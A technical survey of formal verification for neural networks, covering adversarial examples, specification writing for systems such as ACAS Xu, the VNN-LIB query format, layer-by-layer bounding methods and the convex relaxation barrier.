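# Formal verification of neural networks and the composition of correctness proofs

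## Networks, properties and proofs: the background

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a piece of hardware or software can and cannot do. For a neural network, it means proving that every input in some set, usually an infinite one, leads to an acceptable output. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the field back to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always finishes and returns the right number. Most work on verifying neural networks dates from after 2013, when researchers found that accurate image classifiers misclassify some images that look to a person the same as images they classify correctly. By then engineers were proposing networks for tasks such as steering cars, where a rare failure can kill someone.

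### A network as a function

A trained network is a fixed function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. Training chooses the function, by adjusting numbers called weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Verification usually starts once the weights have stopped changing. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the function as a chain of layers, each of which computes

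z_i = σ_i(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i).

Here z_{i−1} is the list of numbers from the previous layer (z_0 is the input), W_i is a table of weights, b_i is a list of constants, and σ_i is a simple nonlinear step called the activation function. The most common activation function in this field is the ReLU, which applies max(0, z) to each number separately. Without the nonlinear steps, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum. A classifier has one output per class, and its answer is the class with the largest output.

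Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes two numbers, has three hidden units (values computed between input and output), and returns

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms add up to x₂, whatever its sign, so the output is max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. This argument is a proof about a neural network, and it covers every pair of real numbers.

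Bollig then keeps the same layout but uses less tidy weights, such as 0.33 and 1.13, which are closer to what training produces. The new network returns roughly the maximum for three pairs of positive inputs: 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These results are not evidence of how it behaves on negative inputs. At (−5, −5), where the maximum is −5, all three hidden units give 0 and the network returns only its constant term, 0.07.

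Larger networks have the same problem, and nobody can spot the bad region by eye. For example, a scanned handwritten digit might have 28 × 28 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and the claim might be that a classifier gives the same answer for every image in which no pixel has changed by more than 0.1. If brightness can be any real number in that range, there are infinitely many such images. With 256 grey levels, each of the 784 pixels still has at least 26 permitted values, which makes more than 10^1100 images. Testing could still be good enough if a correct answer on one image implied correct answers on all the images close to it, as people more or less assumed for a long time.

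### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a change that is hard to see can make a network misclassify an image. They took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation routine to look for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In their printed examples for AlexNet, a leading photo classifier of the time, the network labels every altered picture an ostrich.

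Szegedy and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on handwritten digits. It made no errors on its training images and misclassified 1.64% of the test images. Deliberately chosen distortions averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. Every training image therefore had a failure very close to it, but random sampling almost never found one. Szegedy and colleagues describe these failures as low-probability "pockets" in the space of images.

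Many of the failures also carried over from one trained network to another. The team trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the data, made adversarial images for one, and enlarged the distortions to size 0.1. The other network misclassified 43% of these images, compared with 2.7% of images distorted by random noise of the same size.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Earlier explanations had attributed the vulnerability to nonlinearity or overfitting to the training data. Intuitively, a weighted sum over hundreds of pixels can change a lot when every pixel changes a little, provided each change pushes the sum in the same direction. Random noise has less effect because its contributions mostly cancel out.

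The usual remedy is adversarial training, which adds such worst-case images to the training set. It helps, but Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, still describes the problem as unresolved more than a decade later. She argues that robustness is a claim about inputs that are in no data set, so a network cannot learn it from data alone, and someone has to state the property and then check it.

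### The question and the possible answers

Proving that an image classifier is correct would require a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixels show, for example, a dog. Nobody can write one, and as Bollig remarks, anyone who could would probably not need the network. Turing could prove his routine correct because "factorial" has a definition. For networks, researchers settle for narrower properties that they can define.

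Most of these properties fit one pattern, which Liu and colleagues use throughout their survey. Given a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the verification question is whether the network f maps every input in X to an output in Y. The condition x ∈ X is the precondition, f(x) ∈ Y is the postcondition, and together they form a specification. Researchers have designed special languages for writing specifications. In local robustness, X contains every image within some distance ε of a chosen image, and Y contains every list of outputs in which the right class has the largest value.

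An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to disprove the property. For example, the input (−5, −5) disproves the claim that, for any two inputs between −10 and 10, the output of Bollig's second network is within 0.5 of the larger input. Adversarial examples are counterexamples to local robustness.

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and gives one of three answers: proved, violated or unknown. "Violated" normally comes with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. "Proved" is a claim about everything in X, so no single run can confirm it. "Unknown" means the verifier reached no conclusion, often because it ran out of time. The scoring rules of the field's annual competition suggest how users weigh these answers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification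 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, an unknown earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. The networks in that contest varied enormously in size. One test of a flight controller's stability used 275 parameters (weights and constants), while one image classifier had 138 million.

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question in its class. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. It is just as easy to avoid unknowns by giving up soundness, for example by searching for counterexamples for an hour and reporting "proved" if none are found. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that such a search never rejects a true property, because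 a true property has no counterexamples. But it will approve a false property whenever it fails to find a counterexample, and adversarial examples can be very hard to find.

Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce on X and possibly others. If this set lies inside Y, the property holds. If part of it lies outside Y, the result is inconclusive, because the points outside Y may be real outputs or by-products of the approximation.

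Albarghouthi gives a deliberately simple example of a network for which a verifier can fail to prove a true property. The network sends its input x along one path and −x along another, then adds the two, so the output is always 0. If x ranges from 0 to 1, the first path carries values between 0 and 1, and the second carries values between −1 and 0. A verifier that records only those ranges, and does not record that both come from the same x, concludes that the sum lies between −1 and 1. This bound is correct but loose. It is enough to prove that the output stays below 2, but to the question of whether the output stays below 0.5 the verifier has to return "unknown", even though no counterexample exists.

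Complete verification is possible in principle for ReLU networks. Bollig shows that an algorithm can decide whether a network meets its specification, provided the specification uses only linear inequalities and the usual logical connectives. Each ReLU has two cases. If its input z is at most 0, it outputs 0, and otherwise it outputs z. Writing out these cases for every ReLU turns the network into one long formula in a logic that has a complete decision procedure. However, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case, and a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of cases. Methods throughout the field therefore trade off between rough bounds that can be computed quickly and exact answers that may take too long to compute.

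### What a proof covers

A proof covers only the stated property, the stated inputs and the mathematical model of the network, and each of these limits matters in practice. A network that labels every picture "dog" is useless, yet it satisfies every local robustness property for dog pictures. A proof about the neighbourhood of one photograph does not extend to other photographs. The proof also treats the network as a function on exact real numbers, whereas the deployed program rounds at nearly every step and may add numbers in a different order on different machines. Szász and colleagues show that this difference can be large enough to hide deliberately planted behaviour from a verifier.

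Even with those limits, a proof is a different kind of evidence from a test score or a statistical estimate. A test score is the fraction of a particular sample that the network got right. A statistical estimate also supports a conclusion about untested inputs. For example, if 3,000 random draws from X all pass, the failure rate under that sampling method is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. That is enough for some purposes, and one family of methods, randomized smoothing, is designed to give robustness with high probability instead of certainty. But the estimate depends on how the inputs are drawn. The digit classifier of Szegedy and colleagues would have passed a test with random noise of size 0.1 perfectly, yet an opponent who chose the distortions could have made it fail every time.

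Researchers had hoped to explain a network's inner workings by finding the images that most strongly activate a given hidden unit, and these images did tend to share a recognisable feature. But Szegedy and colleagues found equally coherent sets of images using random combinations of units. They also observed that this kind of analysis does not explain how the network behaves on inputs nobody has inspected. Verification, by contrast, does not explain the inner workings. Albarghouthi notes that the properties it checks concern only inputs and outputs, so a network can be proved robust while nobody understands how it reaches its answers.

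### Handing over proofs and joining them

Verifiers are large programs with bugs, and the person relying on a network may trust neither the company that trained it nor the tool that approved it. In proof-carrying code, a scheme that George Necula introduced in the 1990s for ordinary software, the supplier provides a proof that the code is safe, and the receiver checks the proof before running the code. Checking a proof can be far easier than finding one, so the checker can be a program small enough for people to inspect. Komendantskaya argues for extending the idea to programs that contain neural networks.

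Composition means proving something about a whole system from proofs about its parts. System builders want it because the parts need different tools and change at different times. Komendantskaya's toy example is a car following another car. One proof shows that the network brakes at rate B or harder whenever the gap exceeds v²/2B, the distance needed to eliminate a closing speed of v. Another shows, from the equations of motion, that any controller with this property avoids a collision if the gap is long enough at the start. After retraining the network, the builder has to redo only the first proof. Problems tend to arise where the parts meet, so engineers write down what each part assumes and guarantees as a contract. The network's proof may assume sensor readings that the sensors do not always deliver. Separate bounds on two parts may lose a relation between them that the whole system depends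 on, as happened with x and −x. And because the car's own motion changes the next reading, a proof that one step is safe does not by itself show that later steps are safe.

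## Writing down the property to be proved

In the car-following example, the network's part of the proof was one inequality about how hard it brakes, which someone had to choose. A verifier cannot detect whether a property is worth proving, so the proof's usefulness depends on that choice. Most of the properties researchers have written for networks are of five kinds.

### One run or two

Local robustness concerns the surroundings of one chosen input x₀. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as

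for all x: if ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x₀) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where ε and δ are small constants and the double bars measure distance. For images, the distance is usually the largest change in any one pixel, and for classifiers the conclusion is usually that x and x₀ get the same label. Because x₀ is fixed, f(x₀) is a known list of numbers, and the property concerns a single run of the network, the one on x.

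An input-output safety rule also concerns a single run. It comes from an expert's knowledge of what the numbers mean, and it typically confines each input to an interval:

for all x: if l ≤ x ≤ u, then f(x) ∈ Y.

Global robustness compares two runs, because it has no fixed centre:

for all x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ.

Here it would be a mistake to require every pair of nearby inputs to have the same label. Any classifier that uses more than one label has a decision boundary, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a variant, confidence-based robustness, that allows the label to change only near the boundary.

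Monotonicity also compares two runs. It requires that raising one input never lowers the output:

for all x and x′: if x_i ≤ x′_i and all other inputs are equal, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Some database systems, for example, use a network to estimate how many records a query will return, and the estimate should not shrink when the query gets broader.

Equivalence compares one run each of two networks, f and g, on the same input:

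for all x in X: ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε.

For classifiers, the requirement may instead be that both networks choose the same class. An engineer may want this property after retraining a network or storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory.

A verifier built for single runs can also check properties that compare two runs, but the problem is harder. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early verifier for ReLU networks, treated two copies of a network as one network with inputs x and x′. If the original has n ReLUs, the doubled network has up to 2^2n combinations of cases instead of 2^n, and its inputs are no longer confined to a small neighbourhood. The verifier could prove global robustness only for small networks.

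### Ten rules for avoiding collisions

The field's oldest benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes that turned sensor readings into steering advice, and its size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Forty-five small networks, together under 3 megabytes, could replace it. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and handles one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds).

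That leaves five inputs: the distance ρ and angle θ to the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading ψ relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and for a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of these networks. Property φ₃ covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards one's own aircraft. In feet, radians and feet per second, its precondition is

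1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960.

A heading of π, about 3.14, would point in exactly the opposite direction. The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Reluplex proved φ₃ for all 42 networks to which it applies, in just under eight hours in total.

This result is narrow. Two aircraft 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet. φ₃ also rules out only "clear of conflict", so a network that advised turning towards the intruder would satisfy it.

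Sometimes a counterexample reveals a mistake in the rule rather than in the network. Property φ₂ requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 of the 36 networks tested, but on review the behaviour was judged acceptable. The rule had not allowed for the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The counterexample to φ₈, a rule about aircraft with a large vertical separation, did reveal a fault in the network, whose output for that input differed from the lookup table's. The remedy was to retrain the network.

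### Asking for a counterexample

Users give a verifier the negation of the property. To prove that P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every x, they ask whether some x makes P(x) true and Q(f(x)) false. If the answer is "satisfiable", the verifier returns such an x as a counterexample. If it is "unsatisfiable", the property holds. The query for φ₃ keeps the input bounds and adds four inequalities, which require the score for "clear of conflict" to be no higher than each of the other four scores. For local robustness, the negation is a list of alternatives: class 1 scores at least as high as the right class, or class 2 does, and so on.

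Mistakes in this step are easy to miss. If someone mistypes the bounds on ρ so that the lower one exceeds the upper one, no input meets the precondition. No counterexample can then exist, so a sound verifier will report the property as proved for any network. The user may also have to convert units. The documentation of DNNV, a toolkit for writing such queries, shows that the ACAS Xu networks take rescaled inputs.

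Since 2021 the annual competition has used a common query format, VNN-LIB, with the network in a separate file in the general exchange format ONNX. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB was simple to read but had no formal grammar, and tools came to accept incompatible variants. It also could not specify whether numbers were exact reals or the rounded numbers that computers use. A query could mention only one network, with one block of inputs and one of outputs, and could not refer to the values in between. Comparing two runs of a network required merging two copies of it into a single file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that the merged file is not the one people deploy, and that merging prevents a verifier from reusing results about one copy for the other.

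Queries were also long. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a robustness property for a classifier with 792 inputs and ten classes, which takes one line on paper and a couple of thousand in VNN-LIB 1.0. Ladner and colleagues record that some benchmark authors altered the network to work around the format's limits. One team wanted to compare a controller's output with a linear formula in its inputs, so they added connections that copy the inputs to the output layer. Another team was checking predictions about a power grid and built the grid's sine and cosine equations into the network because the format has no trigonometric functions.

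Matthew Daggitt, one of the designers of VNN-LIB 2.0, announced its release on the field's mailing list, vnn-list, in December 2025. The new version has a formal grammar, and every query declares the networks it uses and the type and shape of their inputs and outputs. A query can declare several networks and can refer to values in hidden layers. It can also mark one network as equal to another, or as having the same structure with different weights, so that a verifier can share bounds between them. To check monotonicity, the user declares the same network twice, makes one input larger in the second copy, and asks whether the second output can be smaller.

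Version 2.0 also gives each query a precise mathematical meaning. ONNX itself has no such formal meaning, so Roy and colleagues listed what any network format must supply, such as its number types and the function each file computes, and defined queries in terms of that list. They checked the standard's internal consistency in the theorem prover Agda. A query can also declare its numbers as type "real", which explicitly permits a verifier to ignore rounding.

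Ladner and colleagues also count nonlinear operations among the additions. The new grammar does let a query multiply two variables, though it still lacks sines and cosines. Roy and colleagues, however, describe the arithmetic operations as unchanged. Perhaps both are right, since version 1.0 had no grammar specifying which operations were allowed.

In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track were available in version 2.0, but all were also available in version 1.0, so none depended on the new features. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track existed only in version 2.0, including one on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks and one on ACAS Xu networks that share a structure. These four supplied 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances. The organisers want to move entirely to version 2.0 next year.

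### When no formula exists

ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can state rules about them. A camera produces pixels, and it is hard to define "pedestrian" or "dog" in terms of pixels. Ideally, a specification would cover exactly the images the network will receive in use, but that set usually has no precise definition. Instead, the specification usually states a local robustness property for each of a collection of small balls around known images.

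These balls are tiny. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers, a type of image classifier, allows each pixel to change by 1/255, which is one grey level out of 256. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) points out that balls around reference images may contain no test images. It instead studies a precondition that covers all inputs producing a given pattern of active and inactive hidden units. Such a set can be much larger than a ball, but its boundary depends on the network being verified.

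Another approach is to describe how images vary and have a program generate them. In one benchmark, a generative network takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. This covers variations that no small ball would include, but only among images the generator can produce, and it assumes that the generator draws the vehicle at the correct distance. The MetaRoom benchmark instead uses a detailed 3D scan of indoor scenes to calculate how each pixel changes as a camera moves, for movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

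The safeNLP benchmark applies a similar idea to sentences. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks, so a developer might want a small classifier that reliably recognises the question. For each such sentence in a data set, safeNLP generates variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. Sentence-BERT, a program designed to give sentences of similar meaning similar numbers, turns each variant into a list of 30 numbers called an embedding. The benchmark then uses the smallest box containing all the variants' embeddings, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right label at every point in the box. There are 1,080 of these queries, some of them about medical questions.

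A successful proof means that any sentence whose embedding falls in the box gets that label, including sentences nobody has thought of. But it does not show that the next rewording will fall in the box, because it covers only the classifier, not Sentence-BERT. It also does not show that all sentences in the box have the same meaning. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, far more than the number of sentences used to draw it, so most of it is unexplored. If a sentence with a different meaning falls inside, the proof guarantees that the classifier will get it wrong. How useful the guarantee is depends on how many rewordings from real users fall in the boxes, which has to be measured.

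### Are these the right properties?

People want to know that a car will stop for pedestrians, but verifiers prove that a label stays the same after a change of one grey level, or that one of five scores is not the lowest in a narrow range of encounters. Some researchers acknowledge this gap. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), a paper on faster verification methods, concedes that formal robustness differs from everyday robustness and warns against a "false sense of complacency".

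In reply, one can argue that the property proved about the network does not have to be the one people care about, as long as it implies that one. The car-following proof works this way. Komendantskaya's general scheme adds a step between the proof about the network and the proof about the system. The property proved about the network concerns rescaled numbers, and the added step shows that any network with this property also behaves acceptably in terms of real quantities. On this view, the braking inequality is worth proving, even if it looks uninteresting on its own, because the proof of no collision depends on it.

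This seems right for controllers, where "gap" and "speed" have definitions. It helps much less with perception, because the middle step would need a definition of "pedestrian" and there isn't one. A weaker argument still supports checking the narrow property as a minimum, since a network that changes its answer when a photograph changes by one grey level is unlikely to be reliable on the road.

### Training towards a specification

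Ordinary training does not optimize for any of these properties, so networks often lack them. One remedy is to turn the specification into a loss, the number that training minimizes. A requirement a ≤ b can become max(0, a − b), which is zero when the requirement holds and grows with the violation.

Logical connectives are harder to translate. Suppose each requirement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. If "A and B" gets the smaller of the two degrees, training works only on the weaker requirement. With degrees of 0.2 and 0.6, for example, a small improvement to the second changes nothing. Multiplying the degrees rewards progress on both, but then "A and A" can be less true than A. If A has degree 0.5, "A and A" has degree 0.25.

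Every specification in this section also contains an "if" and a "for all". Komendantskaya reports that, among several well-known logics of this kind, only Gödel's has rules that derive all the valid formulas and no others once "for all" is included. In Gödel's logic, "if A then B" has degree 1 when B is at least as true as A, and otherwise has the degree of B. If A is at 0.5 and B falls from 0.5 to 0.49, the whole statement drops from 1 to 0.49. Gradient descent, the standard training method, follows slopes and works poorly with jumps like this. Capucci recently proposed replacing "for all" with a kind of average that can be weighted towards extreme cases, but no full logic has been built on it yet.

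A low loss does not prove that a network has the desired property, because training tries only finitely many inputs. Researchers have also found that the property a network was trained for differed slightly from the one the verifier checked, even for simple robustness. The specification language Vehicle addresses this mismatch by compiling a single specification into both the loss and the verifier's query.

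Other training methods build the verifier's bounds into the loss. They give stronger guarantees but can express few properties besides robustness, and training for robustness to larger changes appears to reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained this way for pixel changes of up to 2/255. It labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove the answer robust for 66.0%. When the same design is trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

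## Bounding a network's outputs layer by layer

Training against a verifier's bounds is practical only if the bounds are cheap to compute. The usual approach is to push the whole set of inputs through the network one layer at a time, keeping a simplified description of the set at each layer. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how the main methods do this and where they lose precision. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

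z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂,

h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂),

y = h₁ + h₂.

The claim to prove, y ≤ 2.5, is true because y never exceeds 2. If z₁ and z₂ are both positive, y = 2x₁. If only one of them is positive, y equals that one, which is at most 2. Otherwise y = 0. Checking every combination of ReLU cases like this is impractical for large networks. Bounding methods treat all the cases at once but give looser bounds.

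### Intervals

The simplest method gives every value in the network a lower and an upper bound. Since x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], their sum z₁ and difference z₂ each lie in [−2, 2]. The ReLU turns [−2, 2] into [0, 2], so h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 2], and y lies in [0, 4]. The bound y ≤ 4 is correct but does not prove the claim.

The loss occurs in the last addition. h₁ can be 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ can be 2 only when x₂ is −1. The two intervals do not capture this conflict, so the method has to allow for h₁ and h₂ both being 2 at once.

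If the inputs to a layer Wz + b lie in intervals with centre c and half-width r, the outputs lie in intervals with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. Bounding the network this way therefore takes about as much computation as running it twice. The method is also easy to prove sound, at least if the program computing the bounds makes no rounding errors, because the whole chain is an over-approximation when each layer's step is. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) use this layer-by-layer structure in *TORCHLEAN*. They define a network once in the theorem prover Lean and can then evaluate the same definition on real numbers, intervals or the linear bounds described next.

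### Replacing each ReLU by straight lines

To keep the link between h₁ and h₂, a verifier can bound each by a formula in z instead of a constant. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If u ≤ 0, the output h is 0, and if l ≥ 0, it is z, so in both cases a straight line describes the ReLU exactly. The difficult case is l < 0 < u, when the ReLU is called unstable.

Two lower bounds hold for any ReLU: h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. For an upper bound, draw a line between the endpoints of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above this line, whose slope is u/(u − l). This gives

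h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle, called the triangle relaxation, is the smallest convex set that contains the graph. Its upper line is furthest from the true value at z = 0, where it allows h to be as large as −ul/(u − l) although the true value is 0. Narrower limits on z make the triangle smaller, so tighter limits in early layers also help tighten those in later layers.

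In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This time x₂ cancels, which it could not do with intervals. The bound is still above 2.5 because the lines allow values of h₁ and h₂ that are too high. For example, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, z₁ and z₂ are both 1, so h₁ and h₂ are also 1, but the lines allow them to be 1.5.

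### Substituting backwards

For a deeper network, a verifier could pass all the triangles to a linear programming solver, which finds the best bound they allow, but this is slow when there are many units. CROWN and DeepPoly instead keep only one upper and one lower line per ReLU. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes the two methods as mathematically identical.

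To find an upper bound, they start with the output written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. They replace each unit that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each unit that has a negative weight with its lower line. The result is a weighted sum of that layer's z values. Each z is a weighted sum of the previous layer, so they substitute that, collect terms, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain. They then set each input to whichever end of its range makes the expression largest. The calculation of y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3 followed these steps.

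Collecting terms before inserting any numbers preserves cancellations across many layers. In Albarghouthi's example, this proves that x and −x add up to 0, which could not be proved with intervals. The method takes more computation than intervals because every unstable ReLU needs its own bounds l and u, and finding them takes a separate backward pass for each unit in each hidden layer. These passes are mostly matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly.

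There is some freedom in the lower line. Any line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and DeepPoly normally picks 0 or 1 depending on l and u. To see why the choice matters, take a different claim about the example, y ≥ x₁. This is true, since y − x₁ always equals the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. Using slope α for both units gives

y − x₁ ≥ α(z₁ + z₂) − x₁ = (2α − 1)x₁.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side can be as low as −1, and the proof fails. With α = 1/2, it is 0, and the proof succeeds. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, adjusting them for the hidden layers and the output together. Every slope it tries gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. It would not improve the bound y ≤ 3, because that bound uses only the upper lines.

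In this year's verification competition, one of the organisers entered a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting the problem into cases. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 544 properties in the regular track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, which splits the problem into cases, proved 1,982. The comparison is a little unfair to SuperSimple because it ran without a graphics processor and some benchmarks excluded instances that plain CROWN could prove.

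### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set in which every value is a centre plus fixed multiples of shared symbols, each ranging from −1 to 1. In the example, x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so z₁ = e₁ + e₂ and z₂ = e₁ − e₂, with nothing lost. At an unstable ReLU, the usual method encloses the graph between two parallel lines, here z/2 and z/2 + 1, and adds a new symbol for the position between them:

h₁ = z₁/2 + 1/2 + e₃/2 and h₂ = z₂/2 + 1/2 + e₄/2.

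Adding these gives y = e₁ + 1 + e₃/2 + e₄/2, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound matches the one from backward substitution. The lower bound is worse than the 0 that intervals gave, because the lower line now has to be parallel to the upper one.

A single forward pass bounds every unit, but the description grows by one symbol for each unstable ReLU. The shared symbols record how any two values are related, even values in two different networks that receive the same input. PyRAT's developers, whose tool came third in the competition, say this feature let them handle the new queries about several networks or inputs.

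### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large class of these methods has a common limit. For ReLU networks, no method that relaxes each activation separately can give tighter bounds than linear programming with the triangle relaxation at every unit. Methods that use the dual problem, a related optimisation problem, have the same limit.

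This barrier already applies to the example network. The values x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 satisfy every triangle inequality, so no method in the class can prove an upper bound on y below 3, such as y ≤ 2.5.

Salman and colleagues then measured how much the barrier matters in practice. They computed the best possible triangle bounds by solving linear programs for every hidden unit on a cluster of 1,000 machines. Their experiments used more than 22 years of processor time. For comparison, they ran a fast method that bounds each unit with one upper and one lower line, an attack that searches for adversarial examples, and an exact solver with a one-hour limit.

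One test estimated the percentage of test images that an attacker could get misclassified by changing each pixel by at most 0.02. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units and ordinary training, the exact solver placed this figure between 10.16% and 13.48%. The fast method could only show that it was at most 35.11%, and the best triangle bounds lowered this limit to 26.41%. With adversarial training and changes of up to 0.1, the solver's range was 16.25% to 34.37%, the fast bound was 71.34% and the best triangle bound was 61.59%. In both cases, the extra computation for the triangle bounds narrowed the gap between the fast bound and the solver's range, but most of the gap remained.

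A second experiment used an attack to estimate how far each pixel has to change before an image is misclassified. On digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack's estimates were 1.5 to 5 times the certified distances. This evidence is weaker because the experiment covered only ten images per data set and a better attack might have found smaller changes.

Rewriting the network in a more convenient form does not always remove the barrier. Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network computing the larger of two numbers, as Bollig's first network does, has exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs.

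### Bounding several units together

In the example, the triangles lose a relation between h₁ and h₂. One way to recover it is to relax each ReLU together with the sum that feeds it, as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* proposed in 2020. Because x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least −1, h₁ is at most 1 + x₂. Likewise, h₂ is at most 1 − x₂. Adding these bounds gives y ≤ 2, which is exact and proves the claim.

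Multi-neuron relaxation instead uses inequalities that involve several units at once. In the example, z₁ and z₂ cannot both be close to 2, and this justifies

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1.

Adding the separate upper lines gives y ≤ x₁ + 2. The joint version gives y ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, which is again the exact answer.

Joint bounds are difficult to use because there are many groups of units and many inequalities for each group. If every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1, a group of two units has 4 joint inequalities, a group of three has 20 and a group of four has 72. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) therefore apply joint bounds only to two or three units, chosen by a score for how much the looseness of their bounds affects the output. They used these bounds for the first step of a complete verifier, which solved 301 of 344 robustness queries for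 digit classifiers. It solved 202 when the first step used DeepPoly and 94 when that step used joint bounds for nearly all units.

About two thirds of the improvement over DeepPoly came from a single network, on which the number of queries solved rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. On another network, using joint bounds for nearly all units solved all 36 queries, while the selective method solved 29. Many easy queries took longer with the new method than with DeepPoly. A few well-chosen joint bounds can therefore be worth the extra computation, but these results do not establish how large the benefit is in general.

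Bounds can also be loose because of the shape of the input set. If the input can move up to Euclidean distance 1 in any direction, ordinary bound propagation treats the resulting ball as a box, which includes corners outside the ball. For example, the minimum of −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the unit disc is −√2, but the box gives −2. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) avoids this loss with a relaxation that links the units. For a ball centred at zero with n inputs, its bounds are tighter than those of ordinary bound propagation by at most a factor of √n. That factor could be large for images, but the advantage does not apply to the more common specifications that limit each pixel separately.

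Relaxing larger groups of units together cannot remove the barrier altogether. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even the best convex relaxation of entire layers can be wrong by any amount. In their example, the first layer turns a square of inputs into a triangle with two spikes, which end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The smallest convex set containing this shape also contains the midpoint of the tips, (1, 1), which no input produces. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at that point. The network's true minimum is 1, but no method that relaxes the layers one at a time can give a lower bound above 0.

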